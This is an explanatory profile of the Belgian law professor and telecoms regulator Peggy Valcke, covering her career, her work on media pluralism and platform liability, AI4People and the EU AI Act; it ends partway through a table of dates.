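# Peggy Valcke on AI, Media Law and European Regulation

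## Who is Peggy Valcke, and what positions has she held?

Peggy Valcke is a Belgian professor of law and technology at KU Leuven and one of the four members of the council that runs Belgium's federal telecoms and postal regulator. Her field is information law, which covers telecommunications, broadcasting, online platforms, personal data, cybersecurity and, most recently, AI. She has also advised a Flemish minister and a vice-president of the European Commission, negotiated for Belgium on an international AI treaty, and sat for about fifteen years on bodies that apply media and competition law to companies. In October 2025, she gave the second Distinguished Lecture at IViR, the University of Amsterdam's institute for information law, on thirty years of growth in this body of law, drawing on her experience in academia, policy-making and regulation (IViR, 2025).

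Her varied career makes it harder to tell what she herself thinks, because several people make a regulator's decisions and a political adviser's advice usually stays private. What she has written, alone or with co-authors, shows her views directly. A book she edited, or a decision by a body on which she sat, is evidence of little more than her involvement.

Two European organisations recur in her career, and people often confuse them. The European Union has 27 member states, and its institutions pass laws that can bind companies and individuals directly. The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them.

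Two legal ideas also recur. Media pluralism means that independent media outlets have varied owners and together offer varied content and viewpoints. Risk-based regulation sets priorities or duties according to how likely and serious a harm is. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and requires much less of most others.

### Career

The dates below come from biographies published by BIPT (the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications, the regulator where she now works) and IViR, and from *Peggy Valcke*, a profile by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

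| Years | Post | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to now | Researcher, later professor, at the Leuven centre now called CiTiP; doctorate in 2003 | Research |
| 2005–2008 | Media expert in the private office of the Flemish Minister of Media | Political advice |
| 2008–2022 | Assessor at the Belgian Competition Authority | Supervision |
| 2008–2023 | Member of the General Chamber of the Flemish Media Regulator | Supervision |
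| 2019 to now | Belgium's representative in the Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty | Negotiation |
| 2019 to January 2024 | Founding co-director of the Flemish Knowledge Centre Data & Society | Public guidance |
| 2020–2024 | Vice dean for research, Leuven law faculty | University management |
| 2022–2023 | Personal adviser to Věra Jourová, Vice-President of the European Commission | Political advice |
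| January 2024 to now | Member of the BIPT council | Supervision |

Valcke has worked at CiTiP, the Centre for IT and IP Law, since 1996, when it was called ICRI. She later directed the centre and now co-directs it, with a group of about 100 people. Her doctoral thesis was called *Pluralism in a digital interactive media environment*, according to a profile at CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism in Florence. The thesis analysed sector-specific regulation and competition law as they bear on pluralism. Sector-specific regulation covers a single industry, as when a broadcasting law limits how many channels one owner may hold. Competition law is the set of general rules against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers.

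From 2008 she worked with both sets of rules, as an assessor at the competition authority, which applies the general ones, and as a member of the Flemish Media Regulator, which applies the special ones. She held the two posts concurrently for fourteen years. By then she had also seen the political side of media policy while working in the minister's office. The minister was Flemish rather than federal because Belgium's language communities, not its national government, are responsible for broadcasting. The same division of powers shapes Belgium's supervision of online platforms today.

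She has also taught abroad, at Central European University in Budapest (2006–2007), Tilburg University (2009–2018), the European University Institute in Florence (2014) and Bocconi University in Milan (2018–2019).

Her research has long extended beyond the media. BIPT credits her with starting lines of research at Leuven on media platforms, cybercrime, data protection, data markets and AI. The *Peggy Valcke* page in the research database researchportal.be lists 112 publications and 94 projects. Her recent publications include articles on civil liability for self-driving cars, predictive policing and who is responsible for patient data in cross-border clinical research. Nearly all of these have co-authors. The database names Valcke as the only author of the 2018 ethical framework of AI4People, an initiative outside the EU institutions, but a group of researchers wrote it.

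### Her links with the European Commission

Valcke has worked for or with the European Commission, the EU's executive, in several roles of differing importance. In 2022 and 2023 she was a personal adviser to one commissioner, Jourová. BIPT's biography does not list the subjects she advised on, so the post alone does not connect her with any particular law the Commission proposed in those years.

The 2009 study that produced the Media Pluralism Monitor, a set of indicators of risks to pluralism in each EU country, was led from Leuven under a contract with the European Commission. The Commission pays for such studies but doesn't have to act on them. For EU research grants, by contrast, researchers propose the projects themselves. Of ten projects that researchportal.be dates to 2023, six had EU funding, on subjects ranging from child grooming to manufacturing.

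Valcke has no known membership of a European Commission expert group, a body that the Commission sets up to advise it. BIPT, CERRE and IViR list none in their biographies of her, and neither does the International Institute of Communications' *Peggy Valcke*. Several of these profiles mention comparable work on CAHAI, which she vice-chaired, and CAI, where she led the Belgian delegation. These are the Council of Europe committees that prepared and negotiated the AI treaty. The profiles would probably also mention a seat on a prominent Commission group, but they are short and could easily omit a brief or minor membership. Only the Commission's public register of expert groups and their members can settle the question.

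### The Knowledge Centre Data & Society

In 2019 the Flemish government launched a plan for AI with a budget of €32 million a year, according to *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. About €12 million went to basic research and about €15 million to helping companies use AI. The remaining €5 million or so paid for what the plan called "supporting policy", which covered public awareness, training, and advice on legal, ethical and social questions. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (in Dutch, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) shared this €5 million or so with a training academy, a citizen science programme and work on digital skills.

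The centre consists of three university research groups: imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), imec-MICT at Ghent University, and CiTiP, which is the legal partner. A second OECD entry, *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), lists the Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation as its funder. The Flemish innovation minister, Hilde Crevits, opened the centre on the VUB campus. The trade magazine Computable reported her argument that ethical frameworks could set Flanders, Belgium and Europe apart from the world's great powers. The centre was to reach people mostly through umbrella organisations. VUB describes a plan to give these organisations guidelines and courses for trainers so that they could pass the knowledge on to their own members.

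The centre makes practical products, such as a set of cards on the blind spots of generative AI. The cards cover matters such as staff using AI tools without their employer's knowledge, and each has a central question, a short explanation, an example and points for discussion. According to VUB, the centre built the set from expert workshops, the experience of AI trainers and the scientific literature.

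Another product, *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, explains to organisations the AI Act's duty on AI literacy, which means making sure staff understand the AI they use. The EU softened that duty in 2026, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij explained this and other changes in its *brAInfood*, a timeline of the AI Act's new deadlines dated 26 August 2026.

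It also does policy work. *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* reports on its joint project with UNESCO and the Flemish government's digital agency to develop a shared view of how Flemish public bodies should govern their use of AI.

None of this should count as Valcke's own writing. She helped found the centre and co-directed it until she moved to BIPT in January 2024, so she shares responsibility for its direction in its first years. The August 2026 timeline came out more than two and a half years after she left. SMIT's *Pieter Duysburgh* lists Duysburgh, a sociologist by training, as the centre's operational lead.

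How well the centre did in her time is hard to establish. The Flemish government commissioned an evaluation of the whole plan for 2019 to 2023, *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023), which found that interviewees thought well of the centre and its sister programmes. The evaluation concentrated on the research part of the plan and did not set out to measure whether citizens had become more aware of AI or professionals better informed. The evaluators thought it inefficient for the centre to have its own steering group, since its members were largely the same parties as in the steering group for the whole plan. Contact between the supporting policy and the rest of the plan also seemed limited.

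### BIPT and the supervision of platforms and AI

On 27 October 2023 the Belgian cabinet approved Valcke's appointment to a six-year term on the BIPT council, as one of its two Dutch-speaking members. The FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister (2023) announced the decision in *Benoeming van de voorzitter en de leden van de Raad van het BIPT*, along with the appointments of the chairman and the other two members. Council members work full time, according to BIPT. Valcke has kept a part-time professorship at Leuven.

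BIPT has traditionally regulated telecoms and post. It is now also Belgium's digital services coordinator under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU regulation on the duties and liability of online platforms and other intermediaries. The European Commission takes the lead on the largest platforms. A national coordinator supervises the smaller services established in its country, handles complaints and represents the country in European cooperation.

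Belgium completed the institutional framework for this only in early January 2025. Because the language communities regulate the media, BIPT shares the work with the media regulators for the French-speaking and German-speaking parts of the country and with the Flemish Media Regulator, where Valcke sat until 2023. In its report on 2025, BIPT counts the designation of three "trusted flaggers" among the year's milestones. Platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content.

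BIPT's role under the AI Act was still only a plan at the start of December 2026. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were running late. Belgium still had not finished sixteen months after the deadline. The office of the digital minister, Vanessa Matz, told reporters that BIPT would "likely" take on the task together with sector-specific bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The government had set money aside and told the Commission about its planned structure, but Parliament had not yet approved the necessary law or set a date for a vote. Matz attributed the delay to the legal work of formally appointing several authorities at once.

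The gap matters because parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system, according to the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026). A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect at the beginning of December. The week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Belgium has more time for the rules on high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even with full powers, BIPT would not supervise the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for those, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

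*The Council*, in BIPT's annual report for 2025, lists Valcke as responsible for the legal department, staff management and network security. Although she is a scholar of media and platform law, the consumer department handles the DSA and reports to her colleague Bernardo Herman, a former director-general of the French-speaking media regulator. BIPT's decisions on platforms are therefore poor evidence of her views, even though her legal department may well advise on them. The list does not yet assign the AI Act to any of the four members.

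## How does she think law should protect media pluralism when algorithms select the news?

Valcke set out her position in two articles she wrote alone, published in 2011 and 2012. She argued that the law should keep protecting a varied supply of media, make it easier for people to use that variety, and intervene where evidence shows a risk to pluralism, but should not dictate what people read or watch. Both articles appeared before personalised feeds became a main route to the news, and they discuss search engines only briefly. She later wrote about algorithms in more detail with co-authors.

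### What people are offered and what they see

The first article, "Looking for the User in Media Pluralism Regulation" (2011), is about exposure diversity, the variety of content that people actually see rather than the variety on offer. It took up the theme of an expert workshop held at IViR in December 2010, whose discussions Breemen and Helberger summarised in *On the Regulator's Plate* (2012). An authorised Hungarian translation of the article, *A felhasználó helye a médiapluralizmus szabályozásában*, appeared in 2012. Valcke follows the American scholar Philip Napoli in treating diversity as a chain with three links.

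| Link | Meaning | Typical European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source diversity | Varied owners and suppliers | Caps on market share; bans on ownership by politicians or religious bodies |
| Content diversity | Varied titles, channels and programmes | Quotas for European works; duties on cable networks to carry certain channels |
| Exposure diversity | Varied content that people actually consume | Almost none that address the user directly |

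Lawmakers have mostly worked on the first two links and assumed the third would follow. Valcke doubts both steps in that reasoning. In 1995, for example, the British government assumed that having a range of owners would produce a range of editorial approaches, without checking whether it did. Researchers still disagreed about whether concentrated ownership makes content more uniform. Varied content also does not guarantee varied reading, because people can ignore most of what is available.

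She gives two reasons why there are so few rules on exposure itself. The first is that nobody can say what the target would be. A legislator can cap an owner's market share at 30% or reserve half of airtime for European works, but an equivalent rule for the public might oblige every citizen to read two newspapers a day. She quotes the proverb that you can lead a horse to water but can't make it drink, and her second reason is that such a rule would restrict personal freedom disproportionately.

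Valcke is more open to measures that help people reach varied content without obliging them to consume it. She lists public libraries, subtitling, media education, cheaper cable subscriptions for vulnerable groups and national broadband plans. She also leaves room for two more direct kinds of rule, one giving users rights against media companies and the other holding those companies to account if the "diet" they serve is not varied enough. She does not develop either in detail, but the second bears directly on algorithmic news. A duty to rank news more diversely would fall on the platform, not the reader, so it would seem to avoid her main objection. Readers who could not switch the ranking off might still complain of being steered.

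Others have wanted to go further. Natali Helberger, a media law specialist in Amsterdam, agreed in a post on an LSE blog that the state cannot dictate what media people consume. But she thought it could still define what diverse exposure is supposed to achieve, and work out from that what it would look like. A later chapter that cites Valcke, *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age*, likewise accepts that individual rights limit the state but leaves room for subtle ways of promoting diverse exposure.

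Valcke also feared that governments would use the "empowered" user as an excuse to relax rules on owners and content. She pointed out that most shoppers do not even read the ingredients on food labels. Her main example was News Corp's attempt to take full control of the British broadcaster BSkyB. Supporters of the deal argued that enough plurality would remain because people now used several news sources, many of them online. But the internet had mainly extended the reach of established newsrooms. In 2010 the regulator Ofcom found that ten of the 15 leading online news providers were traditional media companies and that most of the others were aggregators.

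She concluded that regulators should study exposure, but should also keep studying sources and content, at least until researchers agree how to measure exposure. Regulators can measure how evenly the audience is spread across outlets or how varied each person's consumption is, and the two measures can give very different results. If half a country reads only one newspaper and the other half reads only its rival, the audience is evenly spread but nobody sees both sides. The same problem arises with feeds tailored to each user.

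### Regulating by risk

In *Challenges of Regulating Media Pluralism in the European Union*, Valcke (2012) considered when regulators should act at all. She thought ownership rules had become too crude because they often covered a single medium, such as traditional television, even as the boundaries between the press, broadcasting, telecoms and information technology were blurring. The rules also bound established companies but not newer rivals.

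Her alternative was risk-based regulation, which regulators already used in fields such as finance, health and safety, and environmental policy. It would limit media regulation to the places that need it, and the same method could be used in 27 countries with very different media. Valcke conceded that the idea might look unorthodox, because threats to pluralism, unlike a bank's losses, often can't be expressed in figures, and because media law constantly involves weighing one value against another, such as free speech against the protection of children.

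A regulator who works this way needs evidence, and she wanted the Media Pluralism Monitor to supply it. The 2009 version has 166 indicators, spread over six domains:

- media ownership and control
- types and genres of media
- political pluralism
- cultural pluralism
- geographic pluralism
- a basic domain for general conditions such as freedom of expression, independent supervision and media literacy

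The indicators are legal, socio-demographic and economic. The legal ones record whether a country has laws and policies that support pluralism, and whether they work. The socio-demographic ones cover the range of media available to people of different regions, classes, ages and sexes. The economic ones cover things such as the number of media companies, their profits and market concentration.

For every indicator, the Monitor's designers began by asking what situation could threaten pluralism. Broadband, for example, gives people another channel for news and opinion, so a country with little of it is missing a chance to widen the supply of both. The Monitor therefore scores low broadband coverage as a high risk, even if nothing there has got worse. Valcke says that "risk" here means a lost opportunity.

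A small or poor country cannot support as many commercial media outlets as a large, rich one, so the same low number of outlets can mean different things. The Monitor allows for this by building a profile of each country in advance, recording its population and average income. All countries are assessed with the same indicators, but Malta is not expected to sustain as many newspapers as Germany.

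The Monitor does not recommend remedies. If broadband receives a high-risk score, the government must still decide whether to subsidise cables, oblige telecoms companies to lay them, or wait for the market. Valcke discusses this under the heading "Diagnosis, No Therapy", and her reasons are largely political. EU countries have long guarded their power over media policy and differ on what pluralism requires. Common measurements let them compare results while each decides how much risk to accept and whether to regulate at all. Recommending remedies would have amounted to proposing a harmonised media policy, which the study's designers had no mandate to do.

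### Two objections

The media scholar Kari Karppinen had questioned whether such a common tool was desirable. In his view, people disagree politically about what pluralism means, so any attempt at a European consensus on it deserves suspicion. Valcke replies that the Monitor measures risks to pluralism rather than the amount of it, covers many dimensions instead of imposing one, and leaves remedies to each country. This answers him only in part, because choosing which risks to measure involves a choice of values. According to her 2011 article, for example, the designers thought separate media systems for minorities were a poor basis for an inclusive society, so they included indicators on whether minority content appears on mainstream channels. That view of cultural pluralism is defensible, but some minorities would dispute it.

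Komorek (2009) objected that monitoring was too soft. In 2007 the Commission had promised a working paper on pluralism, a study of indicators and then a formal communication. Critics saw this three-step plan as a way to quiet the European Parliament and journalists' unions, who wanted legislation. Valcke admits that the plan had produced no concrete results and that the communication had not appeared, but she argues that nothing stronger was realistic. Her own research centre had led the work on the tool she was defending, which is a reason to read her case with some care.

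The Monitor's user-side indicators, as Valcke lists them in 2011, also leave out how search engines and feeds rank the news. They cover the cost of a newspaper subscription relative to income, the number of people public broadcasters cannot reach, and even the influence of bloggers. Later editions partly fill this gap. According to ProMarket, recent results put the risk to plurality above 80% for both media providers and digital markets. These scores lend some support to Komorek's complaint, since measurement has evidently not kept the markets plural, though high scores are not a fault in a tool built to find risks.

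### The law she did not expect

In March 2011 the European Parliament responded to a new media law in Hungary by calling for EU legislation on media freedom and pluralism by the end of the year. Valcke thought it "highly unlikely" that the Commission would propose a directive, because national traditions differed too much, the EU treaties offered no solid legal basis, and technology was changing too fast. An attempt to harmonise ownership rules in the 1990s was so divisive that the Commission never formally adopted a proposal.

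She was right about that request, and she remained right for more than a decade. But in September 2022 the Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act, which the EU adopted in April 2024. It is a regulation rather than a directive, so it applies directly in every member state. Its drafters avoided the legal-basis problem by relying on the EU's power over the internal market, reasoning that differing national rules obstruct media companies that work across borders.

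Among other things, the Act requires the following:

- Member states must protect journalists' sources and the independence of public broadcasters.
- Media outlets must disclose who owns them.
- National authorities must assess how large media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence.
- Very large platforms must normally give recognised media outlets their reasons, and 24 hours to reply, before suspending them or restricting their content for breaking the platform's own terms.
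- From May 2027, people must be able to change the default settings that govern access to media services on devices such as smart televisions.
- The Commission must ensure continuous, independent monitoring of media markets.

The right to change settings and the provision for monitoring fit Valcke's earlier position well. The right gives users control without prescribing what news they should consume, and she had proposed monitoring as the realistic course. The common duty to assess mergers goes beyond what she had thought politically possible, although national authorities still make the assessment.

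Scholars dispute whether the Act reaches the main source of power over news. Reviglio, Bleyer-Simon and Verza (2025) describe how policymakers first let social media regulate themselves, presuming that platforms were neutral, and only later recognised their "opinion power", the ability to shape what the public thinks. Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Between the cracks* that EU law still has gaps on media concentration and on the media's dependence on platforms. Part of the answer lies outside the Act, in the DSA, which, as another post on the LSE blog notes, requires platforms to be open about how they recommend content and to let users turn personalisation off.

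### Does making news easier to find change what people see?

Prominence means how visible and easy to find a piece of content is. Regulating it is a middle option between banning attempts to steer people and letting platforms do as they choose. Valcke led the chapters on prominence, A1 and A2, in the European Commission's *Study on media plurality and diversity online* (2022). Four research centres wrote the study for the Commission, and it represents only their views. Ingrid Lambrecht worked with Valcke at Leuven, and two other colleagues contributed.

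Chapter A1 describes who decides what appears first on a screen. A smart television's maker arranges the home screen and the order of the apps, and a streaming service may have its own button on the remote control. Netflix and Amazon then arrange their own home pages. For search, the chapter explains the main factors in Google's ranking, using results for "COVID-19" as an example. For social media, it divides the workings of Facebook's News Feed into four steps. No single company controls the whole path from device to article. Technical design, commercial deals, users' choices and the law all affect what people see, so one rule for every service would not work.

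Nearly all national laws on the subject implemented one of three provisions of EU law. The first lets countries favour audiovisual services of general interest, the second obliges on-demand services to promote European works, and the third, on access to digital television, leaves countries free to regulate how programme guides present channels. Legislators had begun to treat "prominence" and "discoverability" as aims, but often did not define them clearly.

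Chapter A2 asks whether such rules work. It reviews the academic evidence and assesses five types:

- the position of channels in electronic programme guides and channel numbering
- general-interest content on media platforms
- public broadcasters' services, in both guides and platforms
- European works
- news and journalism on digital intermediaries such as search engines and social networks

The researchers see the closest connection between prominence and pluralism in newer laws that favour services that already carry a wide range of views. That makes sense, because moving a broadcaster with many viewpoints up the screen can expose its viewers to several of them, while promoting a one-sided title may only draw its audience from another outlet.

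This does not prove that prominence rules change exposure. The study describes the rules' effectiveness as "perceived", and its executive summary gives no figure for how much any of them changed what people watched or read. Viewers can also scroll past the first item. More than ten years after Valcke's first article, regulators had new ways to lead people to varied content but still no settled way to tell whether people consumed it.

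The study's call for EU legislation came from other chapters. The chapter on market plurality, led by Elda Brogi, recommended a common EU approach to judging media mergers shortly before the Commission proposed the Media Freedom Act. Valcke was part of the team, but the recommendation is not good evidence that she had changed her mind about harmonisation.

### AI in newsrooms and feeds

Valcke addresses AI in the media most directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Media*, a chapter by Dutkiewicz, Krack and colleagues in a 2025 Cambridge University Press handbook. She is the last of its four authors, all from CiTiP. They treat AI as both useful and risky for journalism. A Reuters system that searched social media for news detected terror attacks in Nice and Brussels before other media reported them. In the Panama Papers investigation, journalists used data-mining software to sift 11.5 million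 leaked documents. The Associated Press and others have automated some articles, and newsrooms use generative AI to summarise documents or draft headlines.

The 2025 chapter does not cover liability, including who is responsible when an automated article gets its facts wrong. Valcke addressed that question in 2016 in work on automated journalism with Pieter-Jan Ombelet and Aleksandra Kuczerawy, who is also a co-author of the chapter.

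Dutkiewicz and colleagues contrast two purposes that a recommender system can serve. Many platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to comment, share or stay longer. Public broadcasters, according to research on the BBC that the chapter draws on, want to reach a more diverse audience. So a recommender's effect on pluralism depends more on the goal its owner sets than on the technique. When a platform pushes one item up, it also pushes others down, and so takes over some of the functions of an editor.

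The authors are more critical of how platforms remove content or make it harder to find. Moderation software either matches a post against known material or predicts whether it breaks a rule. Neither method copes well with context, such as irony or local politics, and the authors point to growing evidence that platforms remove too much, including lawful work by media organisations. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found in 2022 that tools for detecting hate speech often overreact to words that merely name an ethnic or other group, so platforms may remove harmless comments about a minority along with abusive ones.

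*AI and Media* (2024), an earlier version of the chapter by the same authors, lists threats to media pluralism and media independence among the legal and ethical risks. It says that EU law tries to reduce some of these risks but has gaps. One gap concerns the data that outsiders need to check what an algorithm does. The DSA obliges the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, but those researchers must belong to a research organisation or a non-profit body, which the authors say arguably excludes freelance journalists and bloggers. Newsrooms that want to build their own recommenders are also short of data, especially in countries where little material exists in the local language.

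## What has she contributed to EU law on platforms and AI?

Most of Valcke's writing on EU platform and AI law is co-written commentary on the rules. Her most detailed work in this area is about websites' liability for what their users post. On AI, she co-signed an early ethical framework and co-edited two reference books. None of these publications shows that she shaped a particular provision of the Digital Services Act or the AI Act.

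### When is a website liable for its users' posts?

In 2006 the Estonian news site Delfi reported that a change in ferry routes had delayed the opening of an ice road across the frozen sea. Some readers posted abusive and defamatory comments. Six weeks later Delfi received a complaint and deleted the comments within a day. The Estonian courts still ordered it to pay €320 in compensation, because they considered it a publisher that should have removed them unprompted. In June 2015 the European Court of Human Rights held, by fifteen votes to two, that the ruling did not violate Delfi's freedom of expression.

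The sum was small, but EU law had seemed to protect websites like Delfi. Under the "safe harbour" in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host (a company that stores other people's content) is not liable for illegal material if it does not know about it and removes it quickly once it does. The Estonian courts denied Delfi this protection by classifying it as a publisher. The human rights court belongs to the Council of Europe and does not interpret EU law, so it left open whether the EU's Court of Justice would have agreed.

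In *Did the Romans Get It Right?*, Valcke, Kuczerawy and Ombelet (2017) read the Delfi judgment alongside three rulings of the Court of Justice.

| Ruling | Dispute | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Google France (2010) | Advertisers bought other companies' trademarks as search keywords | A host must be neutral to keep its protection |
| L'Oréal v eBay (2011) | Sellers offered goods that infringed trademarks | A host loses protection if it helps promote the offers, or if a diligent business would have noticed the illegality |
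| UPC Telekabel Wien (2014) | Film companies wanted an Austrian internet provider to block a pirate site | A court may order blocking and leave the method to the provider, which must take reasonable measures without needlessly blocking lawful content |

The Google and eBay rulings are hard to reconcile. In Google France, the Court said that a host's conduct must be "merely technical, automatic and passive". Some lawyers think that this condition, which comes from the directive's preamble, was meant only for companies that transmit or temporarily copy data. They think a host can be quite active and still be protected, provided it has no knowledge of the stored material or control over it. In eBay, the Court moved somewhat closer to that view. A marketplace may set its terms, charge for its service and give customers general information, but it loses protection if it helps a seller present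 or promote particular offers.

The other part of the test is what the host knew. A host usually gains actual knowledge when someone tells it about a post. When a victim claims damages, it is enough that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Under the eBay ruling, this depends on what "any diligent economic operator" would have identified.

Valcke's two co-authors, Kuczerawy and Ombelet, had already applied these tests to Delfi without her in *Not so different after all?* (2015), and concluded that the EU court might well have reached the same result. Delfi filtered comments automatically and sometimes deleted them on its own initiative, yet the comments at issue stayed up for six weeks. The human rights court had found them so plainly unlawful that no legal analysis was needed, which comes close to the diligent-operator standard. But Kuczerawy and Ombelet recognised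 that, on this reasoning, a site that moderates its comments gives a court grounds for saying it should have known about the unlawful ones, so operators may find it safer not to look.

The 2017 chapter takes its standard of care from Roman law's *bonus pater familias*, the prudent head of a household whose conduct was the measure of reasonable behaviour. It adds a *bonus ac diligens scriptor*, a good and careful writer, and draws on press ethics. The comparison shifts the focus from whether an operator is labelled "active" or "passive" to what a careful operator would have done in the circumstances. This is appealing because a large news site can reasonably do more than a village forum. But it also makes the outcome harder to predict, and a nervous operator can reduce its risk by deleting lawful comments.

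Valcke, Kuczerawy and Ombelet end their chapter in *The Responsibilities of Online Service Providers* with a section headed "A Duty of Care for the Courts". The heading suggests that they wanted judges, too, to be careful about how much policing they hand to private companies. The abstract does not propose new legislation. The book's editors, Taddeo and Floridi (2017), had a related concern that if companies must decide when human rights apply, the power to judge passes into private hands.

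The chapter grew out of *Did the Romans get it right?* (2015), a talk Valcke gave at a workshop in Oxford. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Google, a party to one of the cases, supported the project behind the workshop and the book. Readers can still check the chapter's legal argument against the published judgments.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

The DSA kept the safe harbour for hosts and the long-standing ban on obliging them to monitor everything they store. It also dealt with the problem that Kuczerawy and Ombelet had raised, by providing that a host does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with due diligence.

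The Act is also more precise about complaints. Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A report gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Suppose someone reports a comment accusing a mayor of taking bribes. The host usually cannot tell whether the accusation is true, so the report alone may not expose the host to liability. A report of an explicit death threat is much more likely to do so.

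Ranking content does not automatically make a host liable either. In its YouTube and Cyando ruling of 2021, the Court of Justice held that automatic indexing and personalised recommendations were not enough to show that a platform knew about specific illegal uploads. The DSA therefore regulates recommender systems mainly through separate duties, which apply whether or not any post is illegal:

- Online platforms must explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use, and any options users have to change them. Small companies are largely exempt.
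- Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user.
- These very large services must also assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their design and use create, take reasonable measures against them and pay for an independent audit.

The systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. They also include negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act expressly mentions media freedom and pluralism. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover, according to BIPT's *What is the DSA?*.

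These duties resemble the risk-based media regulation that Valcke proposed in 2012, but the platform now makes the first assessment itself. Outside researchers scored each country for the Media Pluralism Monitor. A company knows far more about its own recommender than outsiders could, but it has an interest in finding few problems. The resemblance is weak evidence that her proposal influenced the law, because regulators in other fields already used risk-based methods.

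Valcke's clearest comments on the DSA are about researchers' access to platform data, in the co-written 2025 chapter on AI and media. She does not appear to have published an assessment of the DSA in her own name.

### AI4People

In February 2018 the think tank Atomium-EISMD launched AI4People, an initiative to propose ethical foundations for AI in Europe. Its scientific committee had twelve experts and a chairman, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had co-edited the book on online service providers. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) set out the results. Valcke was one of its thirteen authors. Most were academics, but others came from IBM, the technology company Naver and DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association.

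The authors began with 47 principles from six existing documents, among them the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a House of Lords committee. They found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of the ground, and added a fifth:

- **Beneficence:** AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** AI should not cause harm, whether through deliberate misuse or by accident.
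- **Autonomy:** people should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate, and be able to take them back.
- **Justice:** AI should spread its benefits fairly and should not create new discrimination.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

The fifth principle, explicability, supports the other four. For instance, a patient cannot sensibly decide whether to let software choose a treatment without some idea of how it would choose. However, the framework has no general rule for resolving conflicts between its principles, such as the conflict between beneficence and explicability when the most accurate diagnostic system is also the hardest to explain.

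The 20 recommendations are more concrete. Floridi and colleagues wanted governments to check whether courts could compensate people harmed by AI, and to decide with the public which tasks AI should never take over. They suggested an AI ombudsperson, compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI, and zones where AI could be tested under lighter rules. They also called for a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency, and a system for monitoring products after release.

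Some of this resembles the later AI Act, which provides for supervised testing environments ("sandboxes"), monitoring after sale and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Under the Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and national authorities do much of the supervision, so it did not create anything like a medicines agency for AI. Many other groups were making similar proposals by then, so the overlap does not show that lawmakers took the ideas from AI4People.

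AI4People has made the stronger claim that the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 experts, adopted its framework. The group's draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 support this claim well, since they cited AI4People's survey of principles and used the same five. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, have only four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is no longer a separate principle, although "societal and environmental well-being" is one of seven practical requirements. The group also based its principles on the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and Charter, whereas AI4People had started from medical ethics.

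"Adapted" would therefore be more accurate than "adopted". The influence is easy to explain, since Floridi and three of his co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, sat on the expert group. Valcke was not a member, so she can claim a share of the credit for the framework but not for the group's decision to use it.

She also co-authored the follow-up, *On Good AI Governance* (2019), led by the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo. It moved from principles to the design of rules, setting out 14 priority actions and a governance model called S.M.A.R.T. (scalable, modular, adaptable, reflexive and technologically savvy). It favoured a "middle-out" approach, between detailed laws imposed from above and self-regulation by companies. Public authorities would set the framework and work out much of the detail with those who must apply it. This could keep rules up to date in a fast-moving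 field, but it gives the companies that take part considerable influence over their own obligations.

### The AI Act and its moving dates

The AI Act sorts most AI by use. It bans practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, need risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight. Lighter duties apply to chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines, and deepfakes, which must be labelled. The Act adds no specific duties for most other systems.

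General-purpose models do not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The Act gives their developers separate duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and was to apply in stages. The main high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* explains. In November 2025, with the technical standards for these rules still unfinished, the Commission proposed that the rules start once the standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. Nemko Digital's *The Digital Omnibus* gives the dates then under discussion as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems generally and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product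 safety laws. The European Parliament adopted the change in June 2026, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society organisation.

At the start of December 2026, the main dates are these:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
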